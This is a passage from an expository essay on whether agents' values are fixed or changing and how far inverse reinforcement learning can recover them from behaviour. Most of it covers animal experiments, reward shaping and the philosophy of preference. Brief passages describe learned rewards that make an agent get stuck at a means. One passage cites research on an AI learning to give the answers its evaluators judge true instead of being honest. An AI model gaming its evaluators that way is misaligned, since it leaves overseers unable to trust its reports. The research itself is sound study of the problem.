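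In *Risky Theories*, Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) point out a flaw in these experiments. To keep each bird's intake at the planned rate, the researchers made the bird wait longer after a large reward. So the gamble varied the delay as well as the amount of food, and winning it couldn't raise the bird's intake for the day. In 1990 Caraco and colleagues changed the temperature instead, since a cold bird uses more energy. At 1°C the juncos chose the gamble between one and seven seeds, and at 19°C they chose the guaranteed four seeds.

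However, other experiments have often failed to replicate the result. *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* (Houston and Rosenström, 2023) cites a count in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch. The survival model shows how a fixed goal can produce opposite attitudes to risk, but it doesn't reliably predict what hungry animals do.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), rats behaved in a way that a single value stored from past experience can't explain. Whenever a metal lever came out of the wall, a tube squirted salt water, about three times as salty as the sea, into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and soon learned to turn away from the lever. A second lever was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever was followed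 by nothing.

Robinson and Berridge then gave the rats drugs that imitate the effects of a severe salt shortage, which these rats had never experienced. The next day the levers came out again, but without any salt or sugar. The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase, and they still ignored the third lever.

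The rats hadn't yet tasted the salt water in their new condition, so they couldn't have learned that it would now taste good. If they had relied on a stored value for the lever, like an entry in Wentworth's cache, they would have kept away until new experience corrected that value. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain recalculates the value when the rat sees the lever, by combining what the rat has learned with its body's present state.

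*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a model that could produce this effect. Its drive function measures how far the body is from its ideal state. In a simple version, suppose the ideal sodium level is 100 and a squirt of salt water adds 10. A rat at 100 would move 10 away from the ideal, so the reward is −10. A rat at 85 would go from 15 away to 5 away, so the reward is +10. The reward for salt depends on the rat's state, but the drive function stays the same.

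### Can we blame everything on circumstances?

Suppose somebody loves jazz on Monday and can't stand it on Tuesday. Let their utility be c times the hours of jazz they hear, where c is 1 on Monday and −1 on Tuesday. This function never changes, but it favours jazz on Monday and silence on Tuesday. We have made the day part of the outcome, much as we earlier used the menu to remove a cycle of choices. We can do this for any change of mind, so if such a function counted as a person's values, the claim that values never change would be trivially true.

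Consumption capital carries the same risk. If someone tires of jazz, we could say that their jazz capital has run down, even if we can't measure it. Stigler and Becker accepted that their thesis can't be proved directly and asked economists to judge it by how much it explains, but it can explain too much. Kubler (2004), in *Is intertemporal choice theory testable?*, proved that if a household cares about when uncertainty ends, in the way Kreps and Porteus described, assuming that it maximises utility doesn't rule out any pattern of saving or spending over time. A testable theory needs a further assumption about how the household combines present and future utility.

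An appeal to circumstances is more convincing if we can measure them without looking at the choice we want to explain. We can measure the distance to the charger, the sodium in a rat's blood or the temperature of an aviary. We can also easily measure the date, but we can't use the jazz story to predict what will happen on Wednesday, whereas we can use the robot's rewards to predict that it will stop recharging when the charger is four steps away.

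We can also check whether an agent's circumstances or its values have changed by putting the old circumstances back. Suppose the delivery robot has started to idle, and we don't know whether somebody moved the charger to four steps away or raised the reward for idling to 0.5, since either would be enough to make it idle. If we put the charger one step away again, the robot will go back to recharging only if its rewards are the same as before. Robinson and Berridge did something similar with their rats. Once the rats' sodium was back to normal, the salt lever lost most of its attraction, although the rats hadn't tasted the very salty water again.

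This check can mislead us if the agent has learned something. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that a single day of drinking strong salt water changed rats' later preference for salt. The rats might have learned what the drink does to them, without any change in their ends. Similarly, Marshall's music lover won't become a novice again if we take the records away for a week. Conversely, if someone becomes more religious every time they visit their parents, their values may really have changed, even though the change goes away when they leave.

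### Would the earlier self have agreed?

Suppose an agent that can plan knows its circumstances may change, and writes down now what it should do in each case. If u stays fixed, the best plan is to take the option with the highest v(a, c) in whatever circumstances arise, which is what it will do anyway. It therefore has no reason to restrict its future choices, unless it expects to make mistakes or wants to influence somebody else. For example, the traveller by the river would agree that he should buy water if he is ever stuck in the desert.

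In the discussion of *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, one commenter imagines that someone will break into your house tonight and rewire your brain so that you want to commit mass murder. Today, you would ask somebody to stop you rather than buy knives to help your future self. Another commenter suggests that a machine that wants to make paperclips, on learning that it will want something else in a year, might put its money in an account that opens only after it has made a certain number of paperclips.

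If the earlier self would try to stop the later one, that is good evidence that their values differ. Their values may differ even if it wouldn't, because people sometimes set out to acquire new values, as the philosopher Agnes Callard has argued. Someone might take a poetry course because they suspect poetry has something worth loving that they can't yet see. They foresee and welcome the change, but they may still end up caring about something new.

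The check also doesn't help with an agent that couldn't have imagined its new circumstances, such as the rats, which had never been short of sodium and couldn't be asked about it.

### When the values themselves change

Nora Ammann, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, argues in *1. Premise one* (2023) that human values really do change, but accepts that some apparent changes are superficial. If you like chocolates and believe there are some in a yellow box, you will want the box. If you then find out that it is empty, you will lose interest in it, but you will still like chocolates just as much. Ammann doesn't think we can treat every change as superficial, though, because we could always invent a deeper value to explain it. We could explain a taste for chocolates by a taste for good food, and that by a desire for pleasure. If someone comes to love poetry, we could say that they have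 found a new way to get pleasure, but this wouldn't help us predict whether they will also come to love jazz.

Ammann's main argument is that nobody is born with opinions on new things such as space travel or artificial wombs, so people's values must change when they form such opinions. But new situations don't by themselves prove that values change. The salt shortage was completely new to the rats, yet a fixed drive function could produce their response to it. Someone who has always cared about suffering might likewise judge artificial wombs by how much suffering they would cause or prevent.

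The argument works better when a person's existing values don't settle the new question. Ammann describes a child who hates violence. The child might grow up to be a pacifist or come to believe that only a state with a monopoly on force can keep the peace. If the child's early feelings fit both views equally well, they can't have contained the adult's values all along.

But the two adults might also share an end, less violence, and disagree about how to achieve it. We could test this by convincing the pacifist that a strong police force would reduce violence overall. If they then support it, their pacifism was a means to that end, like choosing the yellow box. If they still refuse to use force, their pacifism has become an end in itself. We could test Garry in a similar way by seeing whether he still prefers poetry once it stops giving him pleasure. Both tests would be hard to carry out,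 because it is hard to change what someone believes or enjoys.

Changes like these matter most when people can foresee them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses the decision whether to adopt a child. Some people are fairly indifferent to raising a child, then value it above almost everything else once the child arrives. Emigrating can also change people's values, because they tend to adopt those of the society they join. Pettigrew asks whether people facing such decisions should use their present values or the ones they expect to have.

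Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to choose on behalf of the group. For example, suppose you now value life with a child at 4 and life without one at 6. If you adopt, your future self will value life with the child at 9, and if you don't, your values will stay as they are. Ignoring your past selves, and giving your present self a weight of w, the value of adopting is

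4w + 9(1 − w),

which is more than 6 if w is less than 0.6. With equal weights you should adopt, although your present self would rather not. Pettigrew thinks that the present self may count for somewhat more, and that past selves may deserve some weight too if they made sacrifices for you, but doesn't claim that there is one correct set of weights.

If we call this weighted sum your real, unchanging utility function, we describe how you ought to decide rather than what motivates you, because your choices at either time needn't follow it. The sum also assumes that the 4 and the 9 are on the same scale, but if your values change enough, your utilities before and after may have no common unit, just as two people's don't.

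## Can an agent's values be recovered from its behaviour?

We can learn about an agent's values from its behaviour only if we assume something about how well it pursues them. Even then, several sets of values usually fit what it has done so far, and they may lead to different choices when its circumstances change.

Computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to work out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the behaviour is optimal. Economists use their own version to work out what workers want from a job or how doctors weigh risks against benefits. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that a standard model from economics and one from computer science make the same predictions. The economists' model attributes erratic choices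 to hidden shocks to the agent's rewards, while the computer scientists' model attributes them to a bonus for acting unpredictably. Because the predictions are the same, no amount of data on the agent's choices could show which explanation is right.

### Many rewards for one robot

With its charger one step away, the delivery robot delivers when charged and recharges when low. Suppose we don't know its rewards, and call them d for delivering, c for recharging and i for idling. If it keeps recharging and delivering, the value of the low state is (c + 0.9d)/0.19. If it idles for ever, it gets 10i. So its behaviour is optimal whenever

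i ≤ (c + 0.9d)/1.9.

Here are three sets of rewards that satisfy this condition:

| What the robot likes | Deliver | Recharge | Idle | Highest idling reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parcels | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.47 |
| Everything equally | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recharging, but not delivering | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

A constant reward fits any behaviour, just as a constant utility function does. The robot that dislikes delivering makes deliveries only to run its battery down so that it can recharge again.

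Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the constant reward, under which all policies do equally well. But if our robot's rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the widest gap comes from giving 1 for delivering, 1 for recharging and −1 for idling. We would therefore conclude that the robot likes recharging as much as delivering.

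### The shaping theorem

Designers often add rewards for progress so that a program learns faster, but this can backfire. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal, but didn't penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

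Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. We give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem is that the same policies are optimal with the new rewards as with the old ones, whatever potentials we choose. To prove it, we add up the discounted bonuses over a history that goes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

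[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after Φ(s₀) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. (If we stop after n steps, γⁿΦ(sₙ) is left over, but this approaches zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.) The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent's policy can't change. The bonuses therefore change every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

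The cyclist could no longer gain reward by riding in circles. Without discounting, it would lose as much potential on the way out as it gained on the way back. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is safe in every environment. We can also multiply all the rewards by a positive number, as with any utility function, but any other change might make a worse policy optimal, and we can't rule that out without knowing more about the environment.

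The theorem implies that we can't tell from an agent's optimal behaviour in one environment whether its rewards include bonuses of this kind.

### An original and a copy

Suppose we try to copy the delivery robot by inferring its rewards, and we happen to find a set that includes a shaping bonus. Each state's potential in this bonus equals the state's value, which is 5.26 when the robot is charged and 4.74 when its charge is low.

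| Action | Original reward | Bonus | Copy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 1 | 0.9 × 4.74 − 5.26 = −1 | 0 |
| Recharge | 0 | 0.9 × 5.26 − 4.74 = 0 | 0 |
| Idle when low | 0.2 | 0.9 × 4.74 − 4.74 = −0.47 | −0.27 |

Each action always has the same result, so we can write the copy's rewards as fixed amounts for each state and action. With the charger one step away, the copy acts exactly like the original, recharging when low and delivering when charged.

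Now we move the charger four steps away. The original idles because the trip takes too long, but the copy still recharges. The copy loses 0.27 for every step it idles and nothing for walking to the charger, so it would set off even if the charger were a thousand steps away. Under the original rewards, recharging every time is worth 1.60 from the low state, while idling is worth 2.00.

The original recharges only so that it can make deliveries. The copy gets no reward for deliveries, but its rewards favour recharging over idling whether or not the trip is worthwhile, so it treats recharging as an end in itself.

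This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's bonus depends on the state the robot reaches. When the charger is four steps away, the first step towards it no longer leaves the robot charged, so the bonus for that step should change, but the copy's rewards still include the old bonus.

We can check this by giving the three places along the way a potential of 0 and recalculating the bonuses. Setting off then earns a bonus of −4.74, and arriving three steps later earns 4.74, which discounting reduces to 3.45. With all later rewards and bonuses included, recharging every time is worth −3.13 and idling is worth −2.74. Both are 4.74 lower than with the original rewards, so idling is still better by about 0.4.

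### When a learned reward includes the means

An observer can make the same mistake when inferring people's values from their choices. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if she likes the taste, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and wants to be healthy.

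Their model shows how much harm a small mistake can do. An agent starts in a common state, and each attempt to leave has only a small chance of success, say 1 per cent. If the agent succeeds, it reaches an intermediate state, where it loses 1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, say 100, and then sends it back to the common state. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step.

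Suppose the learned reward function correctly gives 100 for the goal but mistakenly gives 5 for the intermediate state. Under these rewards, a full round earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. So the agent stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible. Any reward for the intermediate state above 0.99, about a hundredth of the reward for the goal, would have the same effect.

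Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this model. Suppose the learned reward mixes the true reward with the value function, and the value function's share is at least some fixed amount, however small. The agent will then get stuck in the intermediate state if the goal's reward is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. The kind of bonus in the shaping theorem wouldn't cause this, because without discounting it is zero whenever the agent stays in the same state.

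They also show how a standard method could produce such a mixture. People compare short pieces of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge each piece only by the rewards it contains, though they may also consider where it leads. If the pieces are single steps from the same state, and people judge them partly by the value of the next state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model with a 1 per cent chance of leaving, the agent then gets stuck if the goal's reward is more than about 1.01.

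The proofs cover only this model, but two features seem to make the mistake so serious. The agent can't visit high-reward states very often, and it can often visit a state with a high value but a reward well below average. Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. A program trained on learned rewards climbed the ladder and stayed at the top. Marklund and colleagues note that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict for most real cases, so we can't infer from the theorem how common the problem is.

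The copy's mistake is milder. Its reward for each action is that action's value minus the value of the best action, which computer scientists call the advantage. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that using the exact advantage as a reward keeps the same policies optimal, but their programs did poorly when they used learned approximations. Even with the exact advantage, the copy goes wrong once we move the charger.

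### What different kinds of data settle

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what we want to do with the rewards. If we want to build another robot that works in the same place, with the charger one step away, we can use any set of rewards under which the first robot's policy does better than every other. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much uncertainty about the rewards remains after unlimited data of various kinds. The table assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and leaves out steps the agent can never take.

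| What we observe | What we still don't know about the rewards |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in each state | Anything that doesn't affect which actions are optimal |
| How often a noisy agent takes each action | Shaping bonuses |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole histories | The unit, and shaping bonuses that give every starting state the same potential |
| A perfect judge's comparisons between parts of histories | At least the unit, and sometimes much more |
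| A noisy judge's comparisons between parts of histories | Nothing |

A noisy agent's mistakes are informative because it makes larger mistakes less often. In a common model of noise, if the robot recharges 80 per cent of the time and idles 20 per cent, recharging must be worth ln 4, or about 1.39, more than idling. This rules out the constant reward, which would make the two equally likely. It doesn't rule out a shaping bonus, because the bonus changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Economists often resolve the remaining ambiguity by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state.

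A noisy judge tells us more than a perfect one. Suppose we ask someone to compare a single step with nothing. In the same model of noise, they choose the step with probability eʳ/(1 + eʳ), where r is its reward. If they share the original robot's rewards, they should choose a delivery 73 per cent of the time and idling 55 per cent of the time. If they share the copy's rewards, the figures are 50 and 43 per cent. A perfect judge would choose a delivery every time whether its reward was 1 or 100, so their choices wouldn't show how large the reward is.

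This relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. It also requires the judge to ignore where the step leads, and Marklund and colleagues give reason to doubt that judges do so.

We can also watch the agent in more than one environment. If the original robot walks three steps to its charger but not four, idling must be worth between 0.16 and 0.21 of a delivery, assuming that recharging earns nothing. We couldn't have learned this by watching it recharge for another year with the charger one step away. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that we can recover the rewards of agents with a particular kind of noise by watching them in sufficiently different environments. Watching agents that have the same rewards but two different discount factors also works.

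If we can't collect such data, the rewards we infer may be useless in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues show how large the error can be when the reward may depend on an action's result as well as the action itself. Suppose an action leads to one of two results with equal chances. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so we can't tell the two pairs apart. But if the first result has a 90 per cent chance in the new environment, the averages are 1 and 8.2. Other pairs that average 1 in the original environment could have any average in the new one.

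If we don't know the rewards, we could also choose a policy that limits the possible loss. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) keep every reward function that fits the data and pick the option whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose we know that a robot has either the original's rewards or the copy's, measured in the same unit, and we have to tell it what to do when the charger is four steps away. Idling would lose about 2.7 if it has the copy's rewards, while recharging would lose 0.4 if it has the original's, so we should tell it to recharge. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, we need more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

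### Maximising R or minimising −R

So far we have assumed that the agent pursues its rewards well, or at least with a known kind of noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. We can observe only the policy, p(R).

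Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is very short, because the planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Without assumptions about the planner, then, behaviour can't rule out any rewards at all. Here are four descriptions of the delivery robot:

| Rewards | Planner |
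|---|---|
| 1 for delivering, 0 for recharging, 0.2 for idling | Finds the best policy |
| −1 for delivering, 0 for recharging, −0.2 for idling | Finds the worst policy |
| 0 for everything | Always produces this robot's policy |
| 1 for whatever the robot's policy prescribes, 0 for anything else | Takes the largest immediate reward |

Moving the charger can't help us tell a maximiser of R from a minimiser of −R. Whatever minimises −R also maximises R, so they act alike in every environment.

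Whether you are maximising R or failing to maximise −R matters to anyone who wants to help you, even though both explanations make the same predictions. An assistant that believes the first will try to get you more R, while one that believes the second will try to get you less.

Preferring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out the minimiser, because we can turn the maximiser's description into the minimiser's by adding two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the rewards. This measure even favours the last two descriptions in the table. We can calculate the policy from any planner and reward function, so no description can be much shorter than the policy itself. The description whose planner ignores its rewards is barely longer than the policy, and so is the one that rewards following the policy.

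A sensible description of a human is probably much longer, because it has to say which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what people really wanted to pay, we would need to know how much the digits changed each price. People also disagree about whether some choices, such as the Allais choices, are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a sensible description, but their argument about the minimiser doesn't depend on this conjecture.

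### Assumptions about rationality

People guess what others want all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about rewards and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. For instance, we might assume that an agent gets more of what it values than it would by acting at random, which would rule out the minimiser. It wouldn't rule out a reward for following the robot's own policy, but we could exclude that reward by choosing in advance which outcomes count and leaving out the agent's actions, as MacDermott and colleagues did when they measured goal-directedness.

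Stronger assumptions let us infer more from behaviour, but they can be wrong. If a chess player keeps falling into the same trap, and we assume they make only random mistakes, we may conclude they like losing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a similar problem with options that a person can't compare, such as the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If we force the person to choose, their choices can look like those of someone with a fixed ranking who makes random mistakes.

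Some assumptions also let us recover only part of a ranking. *Choice via AI* (2026) studies an AI that makes recommendations, when we know neither its ranking nor which options it considers. In one example with three options, we can infer from its choices that it ranks x above y, but z could come first, second or last. With a stricter assumption about how the menu affects which options it considers, we can always recover the whole ranking. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) shows that we can learn something about people's preferences without knowing what information they had, if we assume that they update their beliefs correctly.

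Asking the agent may help too. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two worlds in which a person leaves the same record but prefers different actions. Any method that uses only the record gives the same answers in both worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help, but a reliable statement of what the person wants could. We would still have to assume the statement is reliable, and a minimiser might lie.

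### Looking inside the agent

We might do better if we could see how the agent makes its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and the only hand that would beat her is four tens, which Bob is unlikely to have. But he is playing very confidently. Alice could give up the hand, but she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards.

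She may want the money and think she has the better cards. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and infer from his confidence that he has the better cards. The two goals are opposites for this hand, but both lead her to call.

Now suppose Alice is a program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour, and calls if it is below 50 per cent. The first version seems to want money, and the second seems to want Bob to win. (We could also watch Alice when she knows what cards Bob has, but interpreting those choices would again require assumptions about her rationality.)

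*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a related reason to look beyond behaviour. Developers might train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. The AI might learn to be honest, or it might learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true. The paper proves that no feedback based only on the AI's behaviour can guarantee honesty, even if every judgement during training is correct.

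We can read Alice's goal from her code only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might store something else, and a human brain has no labels. To find a person's goals in their brain, we would first have to work out which parts of it represent the cards, the money and Bob.

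## Is the utility function something inside the agent?

A utility function can fit and help predict an agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it. People disagree about whether this matters. Many economists have held that a utility function only summarises choices, so there is nothing inside the agent to look for.

### Utility as a summary of choices

When Samuelson proposed studying shoppers through their purchases, he hoped to free economics from speculation about what went on in their heads. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended a more radical version of this idea. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue against it and break it down into three claims:

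- Economists should test their theories only against people's choices.
- If two theories imply the same choices, they are really the same theory.
- A theory should represent people's choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

According to a critical review (Econlib, 2006), the best part of the case is that two fields can't contradict each other if they are about different things. A study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. Likewise, if "Ann prefers tea to coffee" just means that Ann chooses tea, no brain scan could refute it. But this protects economics from psychology only if economists mean nothing more by "prefers".

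Philosophers call a related view constructivism, a name that Buchak traces to James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996). On this view, we construct the utility function from the preferences a person already has, so utility is not a separate quantity that people try to increase. Thoma points out that this makes "maximise your expected utility" odd advice. People whose preferences satisfy the axioms only have to act on those preferences, and people whose preferences violate the axioms have no utility function to maximise. The advice can only mean that your preferences should be coherent.

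A constructivist can still believe that utility is psychologically real. Buchak's example is functionalism, which holds that utility is a real mental state, such as strength of desire, but that its role in our preferences is part of what makes it utility.

### Preferences as causes

Dietrich and List defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states of mind. In their example, Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino because he wants coffee and believes Starbucks has some. If "Franz wants coffee" meant only that he goes and buys it, the statement wouldn't explain why he went.

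They also think that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its subject. Archaeologists dig up old pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Economists could likewise use nothing but choices as evidence and still have theories about minds. The main argument for mentalism is:

1. Our best theories of how people choose include preferences and beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that the things our best theories include are real, as we do with electrons.
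3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman reaches a similar conclusion but rejects the comparison with electrons. He thinks preferences and beliefs are already part of everyday life, like tables and chairs, so we don't need a scientific theory to introduce them.

Dietrich and List's argument better supports the view that preferences are inside the agent than the view that utilities are. A ranking is enough to explain Franz's choice, and he could have a ranking without any numbers in his head. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, also takes preferences to be mental states that cause choices, and thinks that someone whose preferences form a cycle may have no utilities for the options in it.

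Even economists who claim to study only choices may need more than choices. In *How mindless is standard economics really?*, Schipper (2009) argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

### Having the goals that make best sense of you

A third view, interpretationism, is that you have a utility function if the best interpretation of you includes one. Dennett's test for beliefs and desires is also interpretationist. According to Thoma, the philosopher Donald Davidson called working out people's attitudes from their actions "radical interpretation", and thought we could do it only by assuming that people are to some extent rational.

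In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a person and want to work out what they believe and desire. Two of Lewis's principles are that the beliefs and desires we attribute should make sense of what the person does (rationalisation) and that they should be reasonable given the person's experience (charity).

A robot's behaviour might be described as maximising R or as failing to maximise −R. If the robot's goal is a hidden state, we have to guess which description is true. But if its goal is whatever makes the best sense of its behaviour, the second description is a bad interpretation, because it makes the robot fail at everything it tries to do.

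One drawback is that if two interpretations are equally good, neither is the true one. Another is that some people may be impossible to interpret. Thoma warns that if we interpret people by assuming they satisfy the axioms of expected utility, we can't make sense of anyone who violates them, and many people do.

### Two programs with the same choices

Suppose two programs each choose one fruit from every pair in a list of ten fruits. The scoring program stores a number for each fruit and takes the one with the higher number. The table program stores a list of all 45 pairs, with the fruit to take from each. Both programs make the same choice from every pair.

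On Gul and Pesendorfer's view, the same utility function describes both programs and there is nothing more for an economist to say. Dietrich and List would say that the programs work differently, and that the difference could matter. We can check by tampering with them:

| What we do | Scoring program | Table program |
|---|---|---|
| Change one entry | Its choices still fit a ranking | Its choices may form a cycle |
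| Add an eleventh fruit | Needs 1 new number | Needs 10 new entries |

For example, if we make the table program take its least favourite fruit over its favourite, it will still take the favourite over the second favourite and the second favourite over the least favourite. No change to the scores could produce this cycle.

We found the difference between the two programs by watching what they chose after we changed them, as a defender of mindless economics could point out. But a theory that treats the programs as the same gives us no reason to expect them to choose differently.

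An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would give both programs the same goals. Beliefs can also be inferred from behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt which shows that if we know an agent's goals, and it chooses well enough across many variations of its environment, we can work out from its choices what it must assume about causes and effects.

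Suppose a program chooses treatments to cure patients. Treatment A works only on people with a certain gene, and everyone knows that treatment B cures 30 per cent of patients. We tell the program what proportion of patients have the gene, and it switches from B to A when the proportion passes one half. It must therefore expect A to cure 60 per cent of those with the gene, since half of 60 is 30. But a table listing a treatment for each proportion would switch at the same point without storing any cure rates. As Levine notes, the theorem doesn't show whether the agent represents this model of the world internally.

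Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts, so they could also read the code. But the principles of rationalisation and charity, as stated here, don't favour the scoring program, because the same goals make equally good sense of both programs.

In practice, a table soon gets too big. With 1,000 fruits, it would need 499,500 entries, while the scoring program would need only 1,000 numbers. Consistent choices among many options are therefore evidence against a table, but they don't prove that the agent stores utilities, because it could follow a rule that needs neither a table nor scores, such as choosing in reverse alphabetical order.

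### The boy who would have taken the smaller apple

Amartya Sen tells a story in "Rational Fools" (1977) about two boys with a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that's the one he got.

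Sen uses the story to distinguish sympathy from commitment. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys seeing his friend happy, he has lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of commitment, because he thinks it is the right thing to do, and was prepared to make himself worse off.

A single ranking of the apples hides this difference. We could split the outcomes into "a small apple that I chose" and "a small apple that he left me", and give the first a higher utility. That would fit the boy's behaviour, but it wouldn't tell us whether he is better off with the small apple when he chooses it, which an adult who wanted to please him would need to know. Sen suggested using more than one ranking, and then ranking the rankings, so that we can describe people who wish they acted on different preferences.

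Dietrich and List make a similar point about a version of Sen's dinner guest who takes the medium apple out of three, but the small one if the large one is gone. The guest may be following a rule of politeness or looking for approval. Both explanations fit these choices, but a polite guest and an approval-seeking guest might explain them differently if asked, and could choose differently in other situations. For example, a guest who only wants approval might take the large apple when nobody is watching.

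### Utility and health points

Richard Ngo objected to Katja Grace's argument because nobody has explained what an agent's internal preferences are. He compared utility with the health points in a video game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points, or that we would understand health better by talking about them.

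Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied in the AI Impacts discussion that such theorems could be very useful. Suppose somebody proved that the best way to decide which patients to treat first is to give each a number of health points. Similar injuries would remove similar numbers of points, so a bullet in the thigh might take 5 points from anyone, and anyone who reached zero would very probably die. This would be a great advance in medicine even if nobody had defined "damage".

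Ngo agreed that this would be great for setting priorities, and compared it to how economists use utilities. But a doctor who set out to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would probably do badly, because they would need to understand cells, tissues and what the liver does in digestion. Ngo thinks that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake, and that we need to understand an agent's concepts, instincts and desires.

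Adam Shimi suggested keeping utility functions but allowing only those that fit some assumptions about how the agent thinks. Ngo was doubtful because early AI researchers had tried and failed to turn internal concepts into mathematics, though Ngo admitted that the comparison was loose.

Kokotajlo and Ngo are mostly talking about different uses of utility functions. We can predict both fruit programs with ten numbers, but repairing the table program requires knowing about the table.

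### Values as feelings attached to concepts

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) tries to describe what human values are in the mind. The proposal starts from the value function of reinforcement learning. A brain can't store a separate value for every situation, so it groups similar situations under concepts. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts covering situations in which we have received rewards, and that the good or bad feelings attached to these concepts store at least part of the brain's value function.

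When a program built by the AI company DeepMind learned to play Space Invaders, it represented game positions with similar values in similar ways, even if they looked different on the screen. This gives some support to the idea that learning values shapes concepts.

Sotala argues that choices alone are a poor guide to values. In a game called Less Is More, a child points at one of two trays of treats and gets the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, even though they understand the rule. It would be strange to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

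Sotala's account also leads us to expect some things that we couldn't work out from a list of past choices:

- **Feelings should spread from an event to whatever leads up to it.** Someone who is afraid of snakes may refuse trips to the zoo, then become anxious about any occasion when somebody might suggest one. A reinforcement learning program similarly lowers the value of states that lead to a bad one.
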